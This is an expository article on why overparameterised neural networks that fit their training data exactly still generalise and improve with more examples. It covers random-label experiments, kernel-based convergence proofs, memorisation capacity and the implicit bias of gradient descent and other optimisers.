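# Zero training error in overparameterised networks and how test error depends on sample size

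## What is observed when a network fits its training data exactly

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. It takes an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and computes an output, such as the name of the thing in the photograph. Training adjusts the weights using examples labelled with the right answers. Deep learning means using networks with several layers of such computation, and most current systems for recognising images and generating text depend on it.

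Large networks often have many more weights than training examples, and they can be trained to reproduce every answer in the training set. These networks frequently do well on new inputs, and they do better when trained on more examples, even though their training error is zero with both small and large samples. Traditional advice in statistics was to distrust such a model, because a perfect fit suggests overfitting: the model has fitted the chance features of its sample along with the real pattern, and will do badly on new inputs. Why large networks often do well is still under debate. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, argue that the newer explanations lack an equivalent to the theorem in the classical theory.

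### Errors, losses and sample sizes

Much of the evidence comes from image classification, especially from CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels. Each photograph belongs to one of ten classes, such as aeroplanes, cats or trucks. Researchers train on 50,000 images and test on the other 10,000.

Suppose the training set holds n examples, each an image x with its label y, and write h(x) for the class that the trained network gives to image x. The number n is the sample size. Then

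training error = (number of training examples with h(x) ≠ y) / n

test error = probability that h(x) ≠ y for a new example from the same source.

Experimenters cannot compute that probability exactly because they don't fully know the source, so they estimate it by the share of held-back images that the network misclassifies. Random guessing among ten equally common classes gives a test error of 90%. The generalisation gap is the test error minus the training error, so it equals the test error when the training error is zero. A network that misclassifies 2% of its training images and 15% of new ones has a gap of 13 percentage points.

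Training lowers a loss, a smooth measure of how far the outputs are from the right answers. It does not lower the training error directly, because a tiny change in the weights usually alters no classification, so the error can't be used to decide which way to move them. The usual choice for classification is the cross-entropy loss, which is small when the network assigns a high probability to the correct class. The standard procedure, stochastic gradient descent, takes a small batch of examples, computes a slight change to the weights that would lower the loss on that batch, makes the change, and repeats this over many passes through the data. The training loss, which is the average loss over the training set, can keep shrinking long after the training error has reached zero.

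A model is overparameterised when it has more weights than it needs to fit its training set exactly. Any setting of the weights that does fit every training example is an interpolating solution, and an overparameterised model usually has infinitely many of them. A learning curve, finally, is a plot of test error against sample size. (Many papers use the same phrase for a plot of error or loss against training steps, which is a different thing.)

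### A learning curve at zero training error

Poggio, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2018), in *Theory of Deep Learning III*, measured the curve of test error against sample size on CIFAR-10. They deliberately used a small network, with five convolutional layers (which apply the same small filters at every position in the image) and 16 channels in each hidden layer. It had about 10,000 weights, whereas a typical network for the task would have had 300,000. They trained it from scratch on subsets of different sizes, minimising the cross-entropy loss. They used no regularisation, which discourages a model from fitting its data too closely, and no data augmentation, which enlarges the training set with altered copies of the images. Poggio, Liao and colleagues (2018) report in *Theory IIIb* that the network was trained for 70 passes through the data for each point on the curve, in batches of 100 images.

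With the true labels, test error falls as the subsets grow, even across sizes at which the training error is zero. Poggio and colleagues then scrambled the labels at random and trained the same network on subsets of the scrambled data. Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2017), in an earlier memo also titled *Theory of Deep Learning III*, describe the outcome by comparing n with the number of weights. While n is far below 10,000, the training error is zero, just as with true labels. Above 10,000, it rises towards the test error. The test error stays at chance level for all n, because scrambled labels provide no information that could help classify a new image.

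The largest subsets hold more images than the network has weights, so at the right-hand end of the plots the network is no longer overparameterised in any obvious sense. It has passed the interpolation threshold for scrambled labels, the point at which it can only just fit them all. With true labels too, the training and test errors draw together. Ordinary statistical theory explains this well enough, since training error becomes a fair guide to test error when there are more data than weights. The evidence that test error falls while the fit remains perfect therefore comes from the smaller subsets, to the left of 10,000. Comparing the number of weights with the number of images is also only a rough measure of overparameterisation, as Poggio and colleagues warn, because some weights may be redundant.

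The experiment used one small network on one data set, without the usual training aids, and the network's accuracy was well short of the best at the time. But it still isolates the effect of sample size on test error, because the architecture and training recipe stay fixed, the training error stays at zero, and only the number of examples changes. Poggio and colleagues thought the fall in test error was easy to explain by the difference between the error, which they plotted, and the loss, which training lowers. They found it more puzzling that adding weights at a fixed sample size does not increase the test error.

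### The same networks on random labels

The scrambled-label runs followed a better-known set of experiments by Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016). In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, they took standard image networks and trained each one twice, once on the true labels and once on random labels. Everything else, including the images, architecture, step sizes and sample size, stayed the same. They republished the work in 2021 as *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*.

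Zhang and colleagues trained networks with 1.2 to 1.7 million weights on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, or roughly 24 to 35 weights per image. Inception and Alexnet are convolutional, while the fully connected networks have no structure specific to images. The paper reports accuracies, the share of images classified correctly; the table gives the corresponding errors.

| Network | Weights | Test error, true labels, with regularisers | Test error, true labels, without | Training error, random labels | Test error, random labels |
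|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 1,649,402 | 10.95% | 14.25% | 0% | 90.22% |
| Inception without batch normalisation | 1,649,402 | 17.00% | 18.00% | 0% | 89.88% |
| Alexnet | 1,387,786 | 18.78% | 23.93% | 0.18% | 90.14% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 46.65% | 47.61% | 0% | 89.52% |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 49.61% | 49.49% | 0.66% | 89.39% |

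All five networks reached zero training error on the true labels without regularisers. The regularisers in the table are weight decay, which penalises large weights, and, for Inception and Alexnet, also random cropping of the images, a form of data augmentation. Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network during training, was not designed as a regulariser, but removing it lowered Inception's test accuracy by about four points.

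Inception reached zero training error with both the true labels and the random ones. Its test error was 14.25% with the true labels and 90.22%, which is chance level, with the random labels. Randomisation destroyed only the relation between images and labels, so any explanation of the lower test error must involve that relation. With the same settings, training on random labels took longer by only a small constant factor. The networks also fitted images made of random pixels, and they began to fit these sooner than they did real photographs with random labels. Zhang and colleagues suggest that random images lie further apart than photographs of the same class do, which makes it easier for a network to give them arbitrary labels.

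They also tried cases between true and fully random labels, replacing each label with a random class with probability p. Every network still fitted its training set perfectly. Test error rose steadily with p and approached 90% as p approached 1, so a network can fit the false labels and still learn from the remaining true ones.

On CIFAR-10, regularisers reduce test error only modestly, by 3.3 percentage points for Inception, 5 for Alexnet and almost none for the fully connected networks. Changing the architecture affects test error far more than adding regularisers. Regularisers also don't reliably stop a network from fitting random labels. With weight decay, Inception and the fully connected networks still fitted them exactly, although Alexnet did not.

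The results are less clear-cut on ImageNet, a collection of 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 classes, where Zhang and colleagues trained a larger Inception network. Without regularisers, the network had a training error of 0.47% and a test error of 40.2%. Data augmentation, weight decay and dropout (which switches off randomly chosen parts of the network during training) together reduced the test error to 22.16%, with augmentation alone accounting for most of the improvement. Regularisation is therefore unnecessary for good generalisation only in the sense that the network does far better without it than blind guessing, which would give a test error of 99.9%. An error of 40.2% is still too high for practical use. With random labels, the same network fitted 95.2% of the training images, again with no adjustment of its settings, and its test error was at chance.

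### A method that always fits exactly

Methods much simpler than networks can also fit their training data perfectly and predict well. One-nearest-neighbour prediction has no weights to adjust. It stores the entire training set and gives each new input the label of the closest stored input. When the input is itself a training example, the closest stored input is that same example, at distance zero, so the label is correct. The training error is therefore zero for a training set of any size, as long as no two identical inputs carry different labels.

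Its test error can fall all the same. Take inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, with the label "low" below 1/2 and "high" above it, and no mistakes in the labels. Let a be the distance from 1/2 down to the nearest stored input below it, and b the distance up to the nearest one above. The method switches from "low" to "high" halfway between those two inputs, at 1/2 + (b − a)/2. It misclassifies exactly the new inputs that land between 1/2 and the switching point, a stretch of length |b − a|/2. With n stored inputs, a and b are each about 1/n on average, and so is the size of the difference between them. The expected test error is then about

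1/(2n),

which is 5% with ten examples, 0.5% with a hundred and 0.05% with a thousand. More examples cannot improve the fit to the training set, which is perfect from the start. They put a stored input closer to each new one, and the region where the method goes wrong shrinks.

More generally, when inputs determine labels without randomness, the test error of nearest-neighbour prediction tends to zero as the sample grows, as Zhang, Liao and colleagues note. If the labels are scrambled, the method still has zero training error, but its test error goes to chance. Nearest-neighbour prediction thus reproduces both halves of the random-label result. This shows that a perfect fit with falling test error is not paradoxical, but it does not explain why networks behave this way. Nearest-neighbour prediction uses a fixed rule between training examples, and it is clear from the rule why extra examples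 help. A network has no such explicit rule, and its behaviour between training examples depends on the weights that training produced.

### Why the training error cannot settle the matter

Three questions are easily confused here. The first is why a network can fit its training set exactly, and why ordinary training finds such a fit. The second is why the learned function does well on new inputs. The third is why that function improves as the sample size n grows.

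Networks can be trained to fit random labels, which no one could predict, so the reasons why fitting is easy cannot also be the reasons why the fitted function is good. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues draw this conclusion from their random-label experiments. The experiments provide little evidence about how test error depends on sample size, because they used the full data set throughout. Two networks could have the same test error at 50,000 images, with one learning curve nearly flat by then and the other still dropping fast. Explaining the test error at one sample size therefore need not explain how quickly it falls with more data. The effect of network size is a separate question. Poggio and colleagues say that their theory addresses why test error does not rise as the number of weights grows, and leaves open why it is low in the first place.

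The training error does not help answer the second and third questions because it does not vary. Without regularisers, it was zero both for Inception, which had a test error of 14%, and for a fully connected network, which had a test error of 49%. It was also zero for Inception on random labels. In the experiment of Poggio and colleagues, it stayed at zero as the sample size grew and the test error fell. *Understanding generalization requires rethinking deep learning?* (Bansal, Kaplun and Barak, 2020) states that training performance could reveal "nothing at all" about test performance. The generalisation gap does not help either, because it equals the test error when the training error is zero.

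Each new training example rules out some interpolating solutions, but that alone would not explain a fall in test error, because bad solutions remain at every sample size well within the network's capacity. A network that can fit 50,000 random labels could fit a few thousand true ones exactly and still misclassify a large batch of other images. One could produce such a network deliberately by adding those images to the training set with false labels. If test error falls anyway, ordinary training must be finding different solutions, and better ones as the sample grows.

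## How a large network comes to fit every training example

### Counting equations and weights

In linear regression, fitting an example exactly means satisfying one linear equation. The model multiplies each of p input features by a weight and adds up the results, so an example with features x₁, …, x_p and label y requires

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_p x_p = y.

With three weights, one example leaves a plane of solutions, two examples leave a line and three leave a single point. In general, with p weights, n examples leave a solution set of dimension p − n if n is at most p and the equations are independent. When n exceeds p, there is usually no exact solution unless the labels follow a linear rule.

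For linear regression with arbitrary labels, the interpolation threshold is therefore n = p. Test error often peaks there, as Dar, Muthukumar and Baraniuk (2021) describe in *A Farewell to the Bias-Variance Tradeoff?*

Much of the counting argument for linear models still applies to networks, although a network's output is not linear in its weights. Cooper (2018), in *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks*, showed that the exact fits of a smooth overparameterised network usually form a surface of dimension p − n, and that wide enough networks do have such fits. A classifier with ten outputs must satisfy ten equations per image. The Inception network in the random-label experiments had 1,649,402 weights, and 50,000 images give 500,000 equations, which leaves a surface of about 1.15 million dimensions.

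This count assumes that every output must equal an exact target value. Zero training error only requires the correct class to have the largest output for each example. This requirement is a set of inequalities, which rule out part of the weight space without lowering its dimension. A classifier can therefore reach zero training error on more examples than the count of equations suggests.

Networks that agree on every training example can still disagree on other inputs. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained 20 convolutional networks on the same randomly labelled images, changing only the starting weights. The networks came to agree almost perfectly on the training images while disagreeing more and more on the test images.

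### Why gradient descent does not get stuck

The existence of exact fits does not explain why training finds one. Gradient descent lowers the loss until it reaches a point where the slope is zero. If the loss is convex, or bowl-shaped, that point must be a lowest point, but network losses are not convex. Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020), in *Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks*, point out that the loss of an overparameterised network is generally not convex even very close to an exact fit. If it were, every point on the straight line between two nearby exact fits would also be an exact fit, but the exact fits of a network form a curved surface.

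Liu and colleagues replace convexity with a weaker condition. The squared slope of the loss must be at least some positive constant times the loss, so the slope can be zero only where the loss is zero. If this holds in a large enough ball around the starting weights, the ball contains an exact fit, and gradient descent converges to one exponentially fast.

For square loss, one can see where such a condition comes from by following the residuals. The residual rᵢ is the network's output on example i minus the label, and the loss is half the sum of the squared residuals. Let gᵢ be the gradient of that output, the list of its rates of change with respect to each weight. If the steps are infinitely small, the weights move at the rate −Σⱼ rⱼgⱼ. The output on example i then changes at the rate of gᵢ multiplied by that movement, which gives

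drᵢ/dt = −Σⱼ Kᵢⱼ rⱼ, where Kᵢⱼ = gᵢ · gⱼ.

The n-by-n matrix K is the neural tangent kernel, which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced in 2018. Its entry Kᵢⱼ measures how far a correction to example j also moves the output on example i. The equation is exact, but K normally changes as the weights move. In a very wide network, a slight movement of each weight is enough to change the output substantially, so K stays almost constant and the equation becomes linear. It then splits into independent parts, one for each eigenvector of K (a pattern of residuals that K only rescales, by a factor λ, its eigenvalue). Each part shrinks as e^(−λt), and the smallest eigenvalue sets the slowest rate:

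‖r(t)‖ ≤ e^(−λ_min t) ‖r(0)‖.

Take two examples with K₁₁ = K₂₂ = 1 and K₁₂ = 0.9, so the network treats them as nearly alike. The eigenvalues of K are 1.9 and 0.1. Suppose the outputs start at zero. If the examples share a label, their residuals are equal and shrink at the rate 1.9. If the labels are opposite, the residuals shrink at the rate 0.1, so the fit takes 19 times as long, but the error still goes to zero. This is one reason to expect random labels to slow training without preventing an exact fit.

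The argument works only if λ_min is positive, which requires the n gradients to be linearly independent. This is impossible if the network has fewer than n weights, so the counting condition is also a condition on convergence.

### The width that the proof requires

It remains to show that K stays nearly constant. The reasoning looks circular, because the kernel stays nearly constant if the weights move little, the weights move little if the residuals shrink fast, and the residuals shrink fast if the kernel stays nearly constant. *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory* (Zhu, 2026) avoids the circularity by considering the first moment at which the kernel would have drifted too far. Until then the residuals shrink exponentially, which limits the total movement of the weights. In a wide enough network, that movement is too small to cause the drift, so the kernel stays nearly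 constant throughout training.

Zhu proved this for networks with one hidden layer and a smooth activation function, and a computer checked every step of the proof. With high probability over the starting weights, the squared length of the residual vector is at most ‖y‖² e^(−λ₀t/2), where λ₀ is a lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel averaged over random starting weights. The network must have on the order of n⁴/λ₀⁴ neurons. In Zhu's numerical examples, this is at least 2.5 × 10¹⁵ neurons for 16 training examples and 10¹⁶ for 32.

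Other proofs require far less. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (2025) cites a result by Oymak and Soltanolkotabi in which the square root of the number of weights must exceed n. For the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, that would still mean 2.5 billion weights, about 1,500 times as many as Inception had. In *Memorization and Optimization in Deep Neural Networks with Minimum Over-parameterization*, Bombari, Amani and Mondelli (2022) came close to the minimum that counting allows. They proved that gradient descent reaches zero loss in certain deep networks once the number of weights between the last two hidden layers exceeds n by logarithmic factors. But they had to multiply the variance of the starting weights in the last layer by d³n², where d is the number of input values. For CIFAR-10 that factor is about 7 × 10¹⁹, and nobody starts training that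 way in practice. Such large output weights let the network fit its data while the other weights hardly move, which keeps the kernel stable.

The approximation fails when the weights move far enough to change the network's internal features, and Zhu acknowledges that this happens in practical networks. *Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures* (Wang, 2026) drops the assumption of a constant kernel and covers transformers, the architecture behind most language models, provided that they meet a width condition. From almost any starting weights, gradient descent with ordinary step sizes comes near a stationary point, where the slope is zero. Every stationary point fits all the training examples exactly, except for those in a set of zero volume. Training could still approach a point in that exceptional set, so the theorem does not guarantee an exact fit. There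 is good reason to expect few stationary points with a poor fit in a large network, but no proof that the usual training avoids them when the network has ordinary width.

### How many weights are enough to memorise n points

A separate body of theory concerns whether suitable weights exist, regardless of whether training finds them. Zhang and colleagues proved that a network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can fit any labels on any n distinct inputs of d values each. One construction uses d weights to turn each input into a single number, chosen so that all n numbers differ. It then uses n hidden neurons, each of which outputs zero below its own threshold and rises steadily above it, with one threshold just below each number. The example with the lowest number activates only the first neuron, the next example activates the first two, and so on. The first output weight is set to fit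 the lowest example, and each later weight is set to correct the next example in turn. Later neurons output zero for earlier examples, so adding them doesn't change the fit on those examples. The thresholds and output weights account for the 2n. For CIFAR-10, with 3,072 values per image, the total is 103,072 weights.

*Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth* (Yang and Yang, 2026) describes deep networks that fit n examples with only about √n weights, up to logarithmic factors, when the input dimension is fixed and the inputs are not too close together. These networks sort the examples into blocks and store all of a block's labels as a string of binary digits in a single weight. Later layers read out the digits for a given input. If inputs can be arbitrarily close together, the number of weights must grow in proportion to n. Much less is known about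 convolutional networks, and *Memorization Capacity of Invariant Convolutional Neural Nets* (2026) cites only one earlier theoretical result.

In both constructions, a mathematician chooses the weights by hand. Packing thousands of labels into one weight also requires extreme numerical precision, and there is no evidence that gradient descent produces such weights.

### How many examples trained networks fit

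Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Just How Flexible are Neural Networks in Practice?*, measured a network's capacity in practice as the largest sample it could be trained to classify perfectly. They trained the network on a small sample and, if it classified every example correctly, started again from new random weights with a larger sample. They checked that each run had settled at a minimum of the loss and repeated failed runs with three other random seeds, so that a failure was unlikely to mean that training had stopped too soon. Ordinary image collections were too small for the larger networks, so they generated 20 million synthetic images in ten classes.

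Most networks fitted far fewer examples than they had weights. With random labels, capacity grew roughly in proportion to the number of weights but stayed well below it. Convolutional networks with true labels were the exception and could fit more images than they had weights. This is consistent with the counting argument because true labels follow a pattern. A network that has learned the pattern satisfies many of the equations at once, much as a linear model can fit any number of points that lie on a line. The interpolation threshold therefore depends on the labels as well as the network.

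Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues compared design choices on both kinds of label:

| Comparison | True labels | Random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks against fully connected networks and vision transformers of similar size | Convolutional networks fit more | Convolutional networks fit more |
| Adding layers against widening them | Adding layers gains more per weight | Adding layers gains more per weight |
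| Stochastic against full-batch gradient descent | Stochastic fits more | No clear advantage |
| More classes against fewer | Harder to fit | Easier to fit |

Convolutional networks keep their advantage when the labels are random, so it cannot come only from better generalisation. The advantage of stochastic gradient descent disappears with random labels, which suggests that it depends on the pattern in true labels. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues also found that networks whose capacity rose most between random and true labels had the smallest generalisation gaps, with correlations of −0.93 for convolutional networks and −0.87 for fully connected ones. This is not very surprising, because a network that generalises well classifies most additional training images correctly before training on them, and so has less to memorise.

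Newer measurements also show that networks with more weights can fit more random labels. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports that small transformers store about 0.78 bits per weight. A random choice among ten classes carries 3.3 bits, so at that rate storing each label would take about four weights. Attri and Guth varied the width of a convolutional network and the number of CIFAR-10 images, n, from 3,125 to 50,000. The width needed to fit random labels grew roughly as n^0.4. The number of weights grows roughly as the square of the width, so the number needed grew roughly as n^0.8, slightly slower than in proportion to n. They ran each setting once and allowed at most 100 passes through the data, so their results depend on how quickly a network learns as well as how much it can store.

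### What changes as the sample grows

Larger samples take more steps to fit, but fewer passes through the data. Attri and Guth trained one of their wider networks with a fixed batch size of 108 and recorded how many passes it needed to reach 95% training accuracy. For n training examples, the number of passes was close to a + b/n, where b was about 75,000 for both true and random labels, and a was 10.3 for true labels and 34.7 for random ones. They found the decrease with n surprising for random labels, because one arbitrary label provides no information about another.

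Each pass contains n/108 steps, however, so the total number of steps is about (an + b)/108. Between 3,125 and 50,000 images, it rises from roughly 1,000 to 5,500 with true labels and from 1,700 to 16,800 with random ones. The term b/108 is about 700 steps at every sample size. Training may need a fixed number of start-up steps, which take fewer passes when the sample is larger, but Attri and Guth do not identify the mechanism.

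Under the kernel account, fitting should also slow down as examples are added. Each new example adds a row and a column to K, and by a standard theorem on symmetric matrices this can never raise the smallest eigenvalue or lower the largest. The largest eigenvalue limits the safe step size and the smallest sets the slowest rate of progress, so their ratio governs how many steps the hardest part of the fit takes. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with random gradients. In that case, their bound on the ratio stays modest while n is well below p and becomes much larger as n approaches p.

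Exact fits also become scarcer near the threshold. *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2021) compares them with a class of saddle points, where the slope is zero but the loss could still go lower. In networks barely larger than the minimum needed for an exact fit, families of saddle points far outnumber families of exact fits, while in much larger networks the exact fits dominate. The comparison varies the size of the network, but adding examples to a network of fixed size should also make exact fits scarcer relative to saddle points.

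If each image imposes ten equations on Inception's 1,649,402 parameters, the parameter settings that fit 1,000 CIFAR-10 images exactly form a surface of 1,639,402 dimensions. With all 50,000 images, the surface still has 1,149,402 dimensions, so there remains an enormous range of exact fits that gradient descent could reach.

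## Which of the many exact fits gradient descent finds

Every exact fit has the same training loss, so the one that training reaches also depends on the initial weights and the update rule. This produces an implicit bias, a tendency towards certain exact fits that isn't written into the loss. For a linear model, we can work out this bias completely.

### Square loss in a linear model

Take linear regression with n examples, more than n weights and the same square loss as before. With residuals rᵢ = w·xᵢ − yᵢ, the gradient is

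r₁x₁ + r₂x₂ + … + r_n x_n.

Each step subtracts a multiple of this sum, so it changes the weight vector only by a linear combination of the training inputs. If training starts from zero, the weights always have the form w = a₁x₁ + … + a_n x_n.

Suppose training ends at an exact fit w of this form, and let w + v be any other exact fit. Both give the same outputs on the training inputs, so v·xᵢ = 0 for every i. It follows that v·w = 0, and by Pythagoras

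‖w + v‖² = ‖w‖² + ‖v‖².

In a linear model, gradient descent started from zero reaches the exact fit with the smallest norm. The gradient for a single example is a multiple of that example's input, so the weights are always a linear combination of the inputs, and the minimum-norm solution is the only exact fit of that form. The same is true when the batches are random.

If a linear model has two weights and is trained on one example, with input (1, 2) and label 5, its exact fits form the line w₁ + 2w₂ = 5, which includes (5, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 2). When gradient descent starts at (0, 0), the residual is −5 and the gradient is −5 times (1, 2). With a step size of 0.1, the first step moves the weights to (0.5, 1), where the output is 2.5, and the second moves them to (0.75, 1.5), where it is 3.75. Each step halves the residual, and the weights approach (1, 2), whose length of 2.24 is the smallest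 on the line. If gradient descent starts at (2, −1) instead, the output is also 0 at first, so the steps are the same and the weights approach (3, 1), which has a length of 3.16. Both solutions fit the training example, but for the new input (1, 0) the first gives 1 and the second gives 3.

The starting vector (2, −1) is at right angles to the training input, and no gradient can change that part of the weights. In *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, Advani, Saxe and Sompolinsky (2020) call such directions a frozen subspace. It has p − n dimensions, like the set of exact fits, so each further independent example removes one frozen direction. Training never changes the random starting weights in these directions, and they add to the test error. Advani and colleagues therefore conclude that good generalisation in this regime requires small starting weights.

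### Stopping before the fit is exact

The same analysis covers early stopping, the practice of ending training before the fit is exact. Advani and colleagues let a linear rule generate the labels and added random noise. They then followed the weights along each eigenvector of the inputs' correlation matrix. If training starts from zero, the expected squared error of the weight along a direction with eigenvalue λ is

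s² e^(−2λt) + (σ²/λ)(1 − e^(−λt))²,

where s² is the variance of the true weights, σ² is the variance of the noise, and the learning rate sets the unit of time. The first term is the part of the rule that the model has yet to learn, and it shrinks. The second is the noise that the model has fitted, and it grows.

Let s² be 1 and σ² be 0.2. When λ = 1, the error falls from 1 to a minimum of 0.17 at t = 1.8, then rises to 0.2. When λ = 0.1, it falls to 0.67 at t = 4.1, then rises to 2, so fitting the data exactly leaves this weight worse than not training it. Stopping early helps because the directions in which the inputs vary little do the most harm and are also the slowest to train. The stopping time is a compromise, however, because it is the same for every direction. Without noise, the second term is zero and there is no reason to stop early.

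### Logistic loss and the maximum margin

With two classes, labelled +1 and −1, the cross-entropy of a linear classifier on each example is the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−m)), where the score m = y(w·x) is positive when the classification is correct. The training error is zero once every score is positive. The loss keeps falling as the scores grow but never reaches zero, so no finite weight vector minimises it.

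Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out where the weights go. If some linear classifier separates the two classes, gradient descent with a small enough constant step size gives

w(t) = ŵ log t + a remainder of order log log t at most,

where ŵ is the shortest vector that gives every training example a score of at least 1. The weights grow without limit, but only their direction affects the classification, and it tends to the direction of ŵ. This is the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training examples.

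In the long run, the examples nearest the boundary determine the direction of the weights, because the loss has an exponential tail. For large scores m, each example's share of the gradient is about e^(−m), so an example with a score of 10 has about 150 times as much influence as one with a score of 15. The exponential tail also makes the weights grow logarithmically. With one weight and one input equal to 1, the weight grows at the rate e^(−w), which gives w = log(t + 1) and a loss of roughly 1/(t + 1).

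The direction of the weights therefore converges far more slowly than the loss. The loss falls as 1/t, while the shortfall from the maximum margin falls as 1/log t. Between a thousand steps and a million, the loss drops by a factor of a thousand, but the shortfall only halves. Unlike with the square loss, the limiting direction does not depend on the starting weights or the step size.

The fit gradient descent finds depends on the tail of the loss, which Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2019) studied in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*. According to Soudry and colleagues' summary of their analysis, losses with polynomial or heavier tails do not lead to the maximum margin. Rescaling the gradients of the exponential loss speeds up convergence considerably, to a rate of log t/√t.

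### The margin in deep networks

Lyu and Li extended the result to many deep networks in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2019). A network is homogeneous if, for some fixed L, multiplying all its weights by any positive number c multiplies its output by c^L. Networks with ReLU activations, which keep positive values and replace negative ones with zero, are homogeneous if no layer adds a constant, and L is then the number of layers. The normalised margin is the smallest score on the training set divided by the length of the weight vector raised to the power L, so scaling up the weights alone cannot increase it.

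Once the training loss is low enough to guarantee zero training error, a smoothed version of this margin never decreases, and its difference from the actual margin shrinks to zero over time. Any direction the weights approach satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions for maximising the margin. A local maximum can also satisfy these conditions, so the theorem does not guarantee the largest margin the network could achieve. Soudry and colleagues also caution that it is unclear in general what a bias in a deep network's weights implies about the function it computes.

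Poggio and colleagues argued in 2018 that the weights of each layer converge to a minimum-norm solution, up to scale, under exponential-type losses but not under the square loss. In a later version, *Theory III* (2019), Banburski, Liao and colleagues argue that the weights converge to one of several margin maximisers. They also argue that stopping training after a long but finite time has the same effect as adding a regulariser, as it does in linear regression.

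Lyu and Li measured the normalised margin while training convolutional networks on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. After 10,000 passes through the data at a constant step size, the margin was about 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ and still rising. Raising the step size as the loss fell brought it to 1.2 × 10⁻³, nearly seven times as much. By then the training loss was below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰, too small for ordinary computer arithmetic to represent. Normal training stops long before the loss gets this small, so the theorems are a better guide to the direction in which networks change during training than to their final state.

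### The size of the starting weights

With the square loss, the starting weights affect the final fit however long training runs. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, analysed a linear model in which each coefficient is a difference of two squares, βᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ². The model can compute the same functions as linear regression, but gradient descent adjusts u and v instead of β. Every uᵢ and vᵢ starts at the same value α, so every coefficient starts at zero.

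For infinitely small steps, their theorem implies that an exact fit reached in this way has the form

βᵢ = 2α² sinh(zᵢ),

where z is a weighted sum of the training inputs. If α is large, the values of zᵢ are small and sinh is almost a straight line there. The coefficients are then themselves a weighted sum of the inputs, which gives the minimum-norm solution. If α is small, sinh is in its exponential part, and modest differences between the zᵢ become large differences between the coefficients. The gradient for each uᵢ is proportional to uᵢ itself, so coefficients that get ahead grow faster. As α shrinks to zero, training tends to the exact fit with the smallest sum of absolute coefficients, called the ℓ1 norm. Such a fit is usually sparse, meaning that most of its coefficients are zero.

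For the earlier example, with input (1, 2) and label 5, the formula gives the following exact fits:

| Starting value α | β₁ | β₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Very large | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 2.04 |
| 0.1 | 0.155 | 2.42 |
| 0.01 | 0.016 | 2.49 |
| Approaching 0 | 0 | 2.5 |

This choice can change how many examples the model needs to generalise well. If only r of the d true coefficients are non-zero, the sparse solution needs on the order of r log d examples, according to Woodworth and colleagues, whereas the minimum-norm solution needs on the order of d. With 1,000 coefficients, five of them non-zero, that is about 35 examples against 1,000, ignoring constants. With fewer than 1,000 examples, both solutions fit the training set exactly, and the model can express the same functions in both cases.

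The advantage exists only if the true rule is sparse, and it is hard to obtain in full. Moderately large starting weights get close to the minimum-norm solution, but the guarantee for the sparse solution requires α to be exponentially small. Woodworth and colleagues suggest that this is why experiments rarely show the sparse limit clearly. With more layers, the transition to the sparse solution happens sooner as α shrinks, and they observed similar behaviour in deep ReLU networks. Large starting weights correspond to the kernel regime, in which the neural tangent kernel stays nearly constant during training.

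For ReLU networks with the square loss, recent theory gives no single answer. In *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent*, Lai, Wang and colleagues (2026) proved that a shallow ReLU model ends close to the minimum-norm solution when the inputs are random and of very high dimension. The gap is of order √(n/Λ), where n is the number of examples and Λ is the sum of the eigenvalues of the data covariance, so it grows as examples are added. They contrast this with a worst case from Vardi and Shamir in which no such bias exists. *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data* (2026) recounts two results by Boursier and colleagues for orthogonal training inputs. As the starting weights shrink to zero, training tends to a minimum-norm fit under a condition that is realistic only with about 2ⁿ neurons or more (about 10¹⁵ for 50 examples). In smaller networks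 it ends, with high probability, at a fit that does not have minimum norm.

### Adam, Muon and other optimisers

Adam, an optimiser widely used for language models, divides each weight's step by a running average of the size of that weight's recent gradients. Weights with small gradients then move about as far as weights with large ones, so the update resembles one that keeps only the sign of each gradient. For a linear classifier trained only on the input (1, 2) with label +1, gradient descent on the logistic loss moves the weights in the direction (1, 2), while a sign update moves them in the direction (1, 1). The direction (1, 2) has the largest margin relative to the Euclidean length of the weights, and (1, 1) has the largest margin relative to the largest absolute weight (the max norm). The two classifiers give the new input (2, −1.5) scores of −1 and 0.5, so they assign it to different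 classes.

*The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) proves a version of this for deep networks with smooth activations. If the step size shrinks fast enough and the direction of the weights converges, Adam tends to a KKT point for the max-norm margin. For Muon, a newer optimiser that equalises the strength of an update across the directions of a weight matrix, the corresponding margin uses the spectral norm, which is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector.

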